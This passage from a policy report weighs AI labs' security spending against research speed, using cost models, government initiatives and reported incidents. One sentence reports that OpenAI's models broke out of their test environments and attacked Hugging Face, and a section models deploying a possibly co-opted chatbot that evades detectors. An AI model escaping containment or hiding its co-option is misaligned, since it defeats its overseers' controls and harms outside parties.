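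President Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force on October 4, named for his preferred term for AI. It coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies and other groups, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Clayton has publicly warned companies about commercial and state espionage, according to Frudd (2026), *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that CISA, the civilian agency that many companies already deal with on security, has no visible part in the force.

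Testing has also advanced, though for a different purpose. In August the NSA was negotiating with developers for access to their models, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. Under a separate order, companies can choose to give officials up to 30 days' early access to a model so that the government can judge how well it hacks. The NSA may learn a great deal about the model this way without learning who has penetrated the company that made it. None of these announcements establishes a way to help companies vet staff.

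Companies have reasons to keep quiet about a penetration. Customers may leave, shareholders may sue, and an investigator may ask the company to leave an intruder in place when the company wants the intruder out. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about the 2023 breach of its internal forum, though the FBI made the arrest in the Alfozan case.

The government is also a customer, and NSPM-11 tells agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, which include a ban on suppliers disabling or changing a system without the government's approval. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for sharing threat intelligence. Nguyen recounts that the Pentagon had already declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military and surveillance uses of its model. A company in a dispute with the Pentagon may not want to give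 officials there a list of its weaknesses, even though being spied on is not among the grounds the memorandum gives for ending contracts. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who comments alongside Nguyen, thinks the memorandum's central problem is whether people trust the administration to carry it out as written.

A company can reduce the risk by agreeing in advance, through its lawyers, whom to call and what to share. It can help other victims without revealing what the intruder stole by sharing the internet addresses the intruder used, the times of the attack and the fingerprints of any malicious files. The imaginary lab may have to rely on exchanging these details with its cloud company and its competitors, because the memorandum's partnerships are for the country's "most cutting-edge" AI, and a 200-person medical lab may not qualify.

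## Dividing money and effort between counterintelligence and AI itself

If the 200-person lab gets no help from the government, it has to pay for protection with money that could have bought chips or hired researchers, and it cannot afford every precaution. A leading AI company has the same problem with much larger sums, and its rivals gain whenever it slows down.

Three small models can help with the decision. They cover a firm avoiding its own loss, a leader protecting its lead, and an owner who suspects that an adversary has co-opted a system. The numbers are invented unless a source is named.

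### How much should a firm spend to avoid its own loss?

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, compared the cost of extra security with the losses it prevents. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of losing a model to thieves, and the theft would cost it $10 billion. Its expected loss is 30% of $10 billion, or $3 billion. Extra security reduces the chance, but each million dollars helps less than the one before. One of Gordon and Loeb's formulas for this is:

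Chance of a breach = v ÷ (a × z + 1)

Here v is the chance without extra spending, z is the extra spending in millions of dollars, and a measures how well the money works. If a = 0.02, the first $50 million halves the chance, and halving it again takes another $100 million.

The company should stop when one more dollar of security prevents only one more dollar of expected loss. If L is the cost of a breach in millions of dollars, that happens at:

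Best spend = (√(v × a × L) − 1) ÷ a = (√60 − 1) ÷ 0.02 ≈ $337 million

This spending cuts the chance of a breach from 30% to about 3.9%. Reducing it to 1% would cost another $1.1 billion but prevent only about $290 million of expected loss.

The best spend depends heavily on how well security works, which is the number a company is least likely to know:

| Spending that halves the risk | Best spend | Remaining chance of a breach | Spend as a share of the expected loss |
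|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $117 million | 1.2% | 4% |
| $50 million | $337 million | 3.9% | 11% |
| $500 million | $725 million | 12% | 24% |
| $5 billion | Nothing | 30% | 0% |

The company should spend little on security if security works so well that a little is enough, or so badly that the money would be wasted. The same arithmetic applies to small firms. If the imaginary lab stood to lose $100 million and its first $500,000 halved the risk, it should spend about $3.4 million.

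Gordon and Loeb proved that for two families of formulas, the best spend is never more than 1/e of the expected loss, or about 37% (e is about 2.718). For the formula above, the ceiling is 25%. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) reports that other mathematicians later showed the 37% ceiling holds whenever each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. Under this condition, the best spend is at most x × ln(1/x) times the expected loss, where x is the fraction of the original risk that remains at that spend. The largest value of x × ln(1/x) is 1/e, reached when x = 1/e.

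Some protection doesn't meet the condition because it does nothing until it is complete. Suppose the only effective protection is a sealed building that costs $1.5 billion and cuts the chance of theft from 30% to 1%. The building prevents $2.9 billion of expected loss, so the company should build it, even though it costs half of the $3 billion the company would expect to lose without it.

Gordon and Loeb leave out such fixed costs. They also assume a single threat that the defender cannot deter, and an owner who considers a certain loss of $3 billion and a 30% chance of losing $10 billion equally bad. They say their model is not meant for national assets or catastrophic losses. A company therefore cannot use the 37% ceiling to limit what it spends on protecting an AI model that could help someone build a biological weapon.

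Their second family of formulas implies that a firm may do best to spend nothing extra on protecting its most exposed secrets. In one example with $400,000 at stake, extra security pays only if the chance of a breach is between about 10% and 70%. Below that range the information is already safe enough, and above it too many people or machines could leak it. An AI company might reasonably spend nothing extra to protect a training trick that half the field has already guessed.

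### When the thief can try again

Ebel and Mitra add an attacker who pays for each attempt and, after a failure, keeps trying for as long as it is worth the money. In one of their illustrations, put into dollars, a breach costs the defender $10 million and earns the attacker the same amount. Each attempt costs the attacker $1 million and has a 75% chance of success. The defender's first $1 million of extra security would halve that chance.

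The defender does better to spend $6.9 million on security than the $1.7 million given by Gordon and Loeb's formula. Spending $1.7 million cuts the chance of success per attempt to 27%. A 27% chance of winning $10 million is well worth the $1 million an attempt costs, so the attacker would try three or four times and have about a 69% chance of getting in. Spending $6.9 million cuts the chance per attempt to less than 10%, so a sensible attacker gives up. Security and expected losses then total $6.9 million, compared with $8.6 million for the smaller budget.

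Deterring a state this way may be impossible. Suppose a state values a stolen model at $10 billion and pays $10 million for an operation, the upper limit for a standard one on RAND's scale. It would keep trying until the chance of success fell to about one in 1,000. In the earlier example, the company would have to spend about $15 billion to lower the chance that far, which is more than the theft would cost it. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice a failed one may expose a spy or reveal a weakness the defender can fix. Spending on detection can therefore help deter a state even when stronger barriers cannot.

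The timing of attacks matters too. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) models attacks that come in bursts, as happened when the compromise of the Trivy scanner led to the one at LiteLLM. In one simulation, each attack directly sets off 0.6 more on average, so each unprovoked attack results in an average of 2.5, including itself. Security in the model also decays as technology changes. In the simulations, a defender who adjusted spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one who fixed the budget at the start. A lab can apply this by reserving part of its security budget for the weeks after an incident, including one at a supplier.

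### Harm to other people

A company that considers only its own losses will spend too little. In 2015, Gordon and colleagues extended the model to include the expected harm to others, which they found raises optimal spending by at most 37% of that harm, according to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024).

Suppose the theft that costs the company $10 billion would also cost everyone else $50 billion. In the first model, the best amount to spend then rises from $337 million to about $900 million. The company has no commercial reason to spend the extra $560 million or so, because the benefit goes to people who are not its customers. It would do so only because of a law, a subsidy or its leaders' conscience.

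### How should a leader divide a fixed budget?

For a company ahead of its rivals, the loss to avoid is the lead itself. Suppose it would be 12 months ahead if it spent its whole budget on AI. If it spends a share s of the budget on protection instead, the lead it can expect to keep is:

Months of lead kept = 12 × √(1 − s) × (1 − p ÷ (1 + 50 × s))

Because of the square root, progress falls more slowly than spending, so a company with half the AI budget would still be 8.5 months ahead. The last part of the formula is the chance of keeping the lead. Without protection, a theft wipes out the lead with probability p, and spending the first 2% of the budget on protection halves that risk.

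| Share spent on protection | Months kept if p = 50% | Months kept if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 10.8 |
| 4% | 9.8 | 11.4 |
| 12% | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 30% | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 8.3 | 8.5 |

The best share of the budget to spend on protection is about 12% if the risk is 50%, and about 4% if it is 10%. A leader who thinks these two risk levels are equally likely should use their average, 30%, which gives a best share of about 9%. Spending 12% when the risk is 10% wastes about a quarter of a month, while spending 4% when the risk is 50% loses more than half a month, and spending nothing loses four and a half months. Under these assumptions, a leader who is unsure should lean towards spending more on protection, but not as much as half the budget.

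*Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that operations less ambitious than stealing the weights could also erase a substantial part of a leader's lead. In the games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), theft of weights or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events. Players who had neglected security often learned only near the end that their work might have been for nothing. The games show how people reason under pressure, but not how often real thefts happen.

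The formula also treats p as fixed, but the leader's spending on AI affects it. A thief who copies a model gets the results of that spending without paying for it, so every improvement makes the theft more valuable. In Ebel and Mitra's model, the most effort an attacker will make is proportional to the prize. A company that doubles its training budget without increasing its security budget therefore becomes a more attractive target with no added protection.

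Suppose the extra AI spending doubles the lead to 24 months but also raises the risk of theft from 10% to 50%. The company is still better off, because it keeps about 20 months of the lead even if it continues to spend 4% on protection. Raising that share to 12% would preserve more than another month. The risk of theft by rivals is therefore a reason to protect the investment rather than forgo it, except in extreme cases.

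The formula also leaves out delay. Protection takes up researchers' time as well as money, and the lost time can matter more, especially at the top two of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' levels of protection for training methods. If strict rules slowed all research by 15%, a company facing a 10% risk of theft would lose more than it could save, but a company facing a 50% risk would gain a good deal if the same rules cut that risk to 10%.

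### When is a suspect system worse than none?

An owner may also have to decide whether to use a system that an adversary might have co-opted. If the system is honest, it brings a benefit B. If it is co-opted, it causes a harm H. When q is the chance of co-option, using the system pays only if (1 − q) × B is greater than q × H, which gives:

Use the system only if q < B ÷ (B + H)

| Use at the hospital | Benefit | Harm if co-opted | Highest acceptable chance of co-option |
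|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters that staff check | $200,000 | $300,000 | 40% |
| Booking appointments | $500,000 | $4.5 million | 10% |
| Advising patients about medicines | $1 million | $49 million | 2% |

The owner should measure the benefit against the best alternative, such as a telephone line and a printed leaflet, rather than against doing nothing. A co-opted system may still do useful work for everyone except its targets. If the owner gets the full benefit whether or not the system is co-opted, the limit becomes B ÷ H. This barely changes the limit for the advice on medicines but raises the limit for the letters from 40% to 67%.

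For the most dangerous use, the hospital needs to be at least 98% sure that the chatbot is honest, and testing may not be enough. Suppose the hospital starts with a 5% suspicion and runs a detector that catches half of all co-opted models and never raises a false alarm. If the chatbot passes, the suspicion falls to 2.6%, which is still above the 2% limit. Passing a second detector would bring it down to 1.3%, but only if that detector catches half of the co-opted models that the first one misses. A capable adversary would try to co-opt the model in a way that both detectors miss.

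Reducing the harm is usually more dependable. If a pharmacist checked any advice to change a dose, the harm from a co-opted chatbot might fall from $49 million to $4 million. The acceptable chance would then rise from 2% to 20%, without anyone learning anything new about the model. The hospital should subtract the cost of the pharmacist's time from the benefit.

No formula can give the value of q. An owner who doesn't know whether q is 1% or 10% should use the system only for tasks where either figure would be acceptable. The hospital could therefore use the system for letters and perhaps appointments, but not for unchecked medical advice.

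### What the labs have spent

There is no known published security budget from a leading AI lab, and no known measurement of how much work a lab loses to strict security. Filings for the companies' planned share sales may contain some figures. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) provides the nearest available number, which is that at least 73% of one leading lab's computing spending in its 2026 accounts went to uses other than serving paying customers. This does not show what share went to security. Statistics from other industries are a poor substitute. IBM, for example, put the average cost of a data breach at nearly $5 million in 2024, a tiny fraction of what a leading model costs.

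OpenAI has published the most about its effort, though it reports people and repairs instead of dollars. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a 2026 security sprint that took priority over everything except critical business operations. More than 250 people worked on over 100 service areas and closed 53 urgent or high-priority problems on the first day. AI agents did much of the searching for problems and wrote all the repairs.

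About 37% of the findings were duplicates, and the agents could reproduce only 19.5% of findings on a running system. Some of the findings they could not reproduce may still have been real problems. Either way, a lab that buys an AI tool for finding flaws also has to pay for the time it takes to sort the findings.

In November 2026, Reuters reported on how OpenAI had earlier weighed security against speed. According to five people cited in the report, which The Indian Express republished, staff began warning about weak security before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. They took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic. Staff complained, among other things, that too many employees could read code and research documents, and that the sandboxes in which researchers test new models did not get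 regular security reviews.

Reuters also reported that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior product executive, took charge of securing OpenAI's internal systems and in August reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to the work. The one-quarter figure comes from a single unnamed person. If OpenAI had 400 such engineers, each costing $1 million a year, moving 100 of them for three months would cost $25 million in pay. Delaying their usual projects could cost much more.

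OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organisations and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls and now regularly reviews its internal tools. After Reuters asked for comment, the company announced another security sprint. Its post, quoted in Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*, offers up to $172,000 for exceptional reports of flaws.

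The company's reply and the employees' complaints can both be true, because most of the complaints concern earlier years. They don't show whether OpenAI spent too little, which would depend on how likely a serious theft was. Employees who worry about security are also more likely than satisfied ones to talk to a reporter.

One case offers more direct evidence that deadlines affected a decision. Two OpenAI employees emailed executives to warn that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the New York Times investigation *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026). The executives replied that the tests had to go as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. Months later, OpenAI's models broke out of their test environments and attacked Hugging Face. The warning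 was about containing models rather than stopping spies, but both kinds of protection can delay a release.

OpenAI has since accepted some delay. In August it paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In November it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its leading models without live internet access, and that its new safety requirements slow its releases. It did not say by how much.

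### The case for security first

In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". In it he expressed concern that China could infiltrate the company and study its technology, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Later that year, after a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages, he shared the memo with some board members. Its title sums up the argument that a lead is of little use to a company or country if a rival can copy the work.

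Arnold (2025) argues in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months, so every delay leaves valuable research exposed. Arnold compares the leading labs to private nuclear facilities and proposes regulating models according to their danger. Developers of low-risk models would face almost no regulation. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test for safety, disclose more and keep certain assets secret. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit data centres, vet staff and classify the methods as state secrets. It would also share the cost, in what Arnold calls a "strategic co-investment".

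The second model supports part of this argument. At either level of risk in the table, spending 4% on protection is better than spending nothing, so the dispute is about the larger and more disruptive measures. The harm to outsiders is also a good reason for a government to pay part of the bill. Arnold's evidence is weaker on the probability of theft. It consists mainly of known weaknesses (one estimate is that attacks costing under $20,000 could paralyse a data centre) and China's long record of stealing other technology. This shows that theft is possible and that somebody would want to commit it, but not whether p is nearer to 10% or 50%.

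### The case for speed

Others think a company protects itself best by staying ahead in AI. Brockman argues that whoever has the strongest models can use them to find and fix flaws before attackers get similarly capable models. Defenders can also give their models direct access to their own code, which outside attackers usually lack.

There is now some evidence for this. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model very good at finding software flaws. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compared large American technology firms that had access with Chinese and Russian firms that did not. Relative to the others, the American firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, and they fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure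 fell by about two-thirds.

However, the number of exploited flaws did not change. The share fell because the firms disclosed many more flaws that nobody had yet attacked. Those disclosures are still useful, since attackers might have found some of the flaws later, but the study does not show that successful attacks became rarer. It also covers only software flaws. A better model would not have made it harder to hide a recorder behind a television, and it may do little to stop an engineer who has decided to sell secrets.

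The argument for speed also depends on security. Brockman wrote that freely available models were only a few months behind the best ones in hacking ability. If a thief copied a leading model, defenders would lose even that head start. Speed can therefore replace some of the work of finding and fixing flaws, but the model doing that work still needs protection.

Some people defend putting speed ahead of security because they see no alternative. Will DePue, who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" because competition is tense. DePue was describing the leaders' incentives, not saying that the choice is wise.

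Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of Anthropic's policy, gives his personal views in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He sees no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed attackers within about two years unless the company pauses development or slows it to a similar degree. He opposes slowing down unilaterally, which is also the policy's position. On this view, a company should seek the greatest reduction in risk for each unit of disruption to its business.

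By that standard, Karnofsky has mixed feelings about Anthropic's spending. Anthropic's earlier policy led it to concentrate on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky calls the limits a reasonable bet but worries that they drew effort away from many smaller, duller improvements. Eight months later, Cathedral broke in through Anthropic's business software. This is consistent with Karnofsky's worry, but one incident cannot prove that Anthropic divided its effort badly.

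### Openness and the people who create the lead

A third group of objections to strict security concerns talent. Machine learning grew out of universities, where researchers discuss their work freely. According to the Reuters report, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that openness to attract staff and because chance conversations can lead to breakthroughs. If a strict rule drives away a talented researcher, the company loses that person's future ideas, which a thief could not have taken.

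This loss is real but hard to measure, so a manager can easily exaggerate it to avoid an unpopular rule. It also varies greatly between measures. Cancelling old passwords and giving coding agents fewer permissions should not stop anyone from talking to a colleague, but dividing researchers among sealed buildings would. John Carlin, a former Justice Department official quoted in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024), says that even in defence against insiders, some of the most effective measures are cheap. He suggests starting with a list of the company's secret data and the people who can open it, and notes that the FBI's regional offices will brief AI developers on the threats they face.

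A company could measure the burden of a stricter rule by introducing it for some teams a few months before the others, then comparing how long experiments take, how many people leave and how often staff break the rule to get their work done. With only a few teams the result would be rough, but better than the guesses both sides rely on now.

### Preparing now and tightening later

A company that does not want to slow down today can pay now to make a later change quicker. This is the idea behind Thiergart and colleagues' six-month target for implementing SL5.

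Suppose the preparations cost $100 million, and there is a 30% chance that the lab will one day need SL5. A prepared lab would then reach it in six months, while an unprepared one would take three years and face expected losses of $1 billion for each year of waiting. The preparations save:

30% × 2.5 years × $1 billion per year = $750 million

Ordering the right chips and choosing the right building would be worth the money even if the chance of needing them were only 5%, so people who disagree about how strict a lab should be today can often agree on both.

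The plan fails if nobody makes the decision in time. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that its models are safe but cannot convince others that they are dangerous. Anthropic adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could not rule out that its models might help people make weapons, and nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. If a company waits for proof before it tightens security, an adversary could steal from it first, and tighter security would not recover what was copied.

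The task force's target of 2028 or 2029 for SL5 may also be too late. The SL5 draft is meant above all for a lab that is about to automate AI research completely. Thiergart and colleagues note that OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028, and that Anthropic's chief executive has said AI may be only a year or two from building its own successor. Once a lab has automated its research, isolation may cost it less than it would now, because the draft predicts that such a lab will earn more from that research than from selling access to its models.

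The imaginary lab can prepare on a smaller scale. Besides the building and staff vetting it already pays for, it can agree on a price with its cloud company for dedicated machines it does not yet need, and rehearse moving the weights onto them. Most importantly, its board can write down in advance which test result or attack would make the lab tighten security, and who has the authority to order the change even if a product is due out that week.
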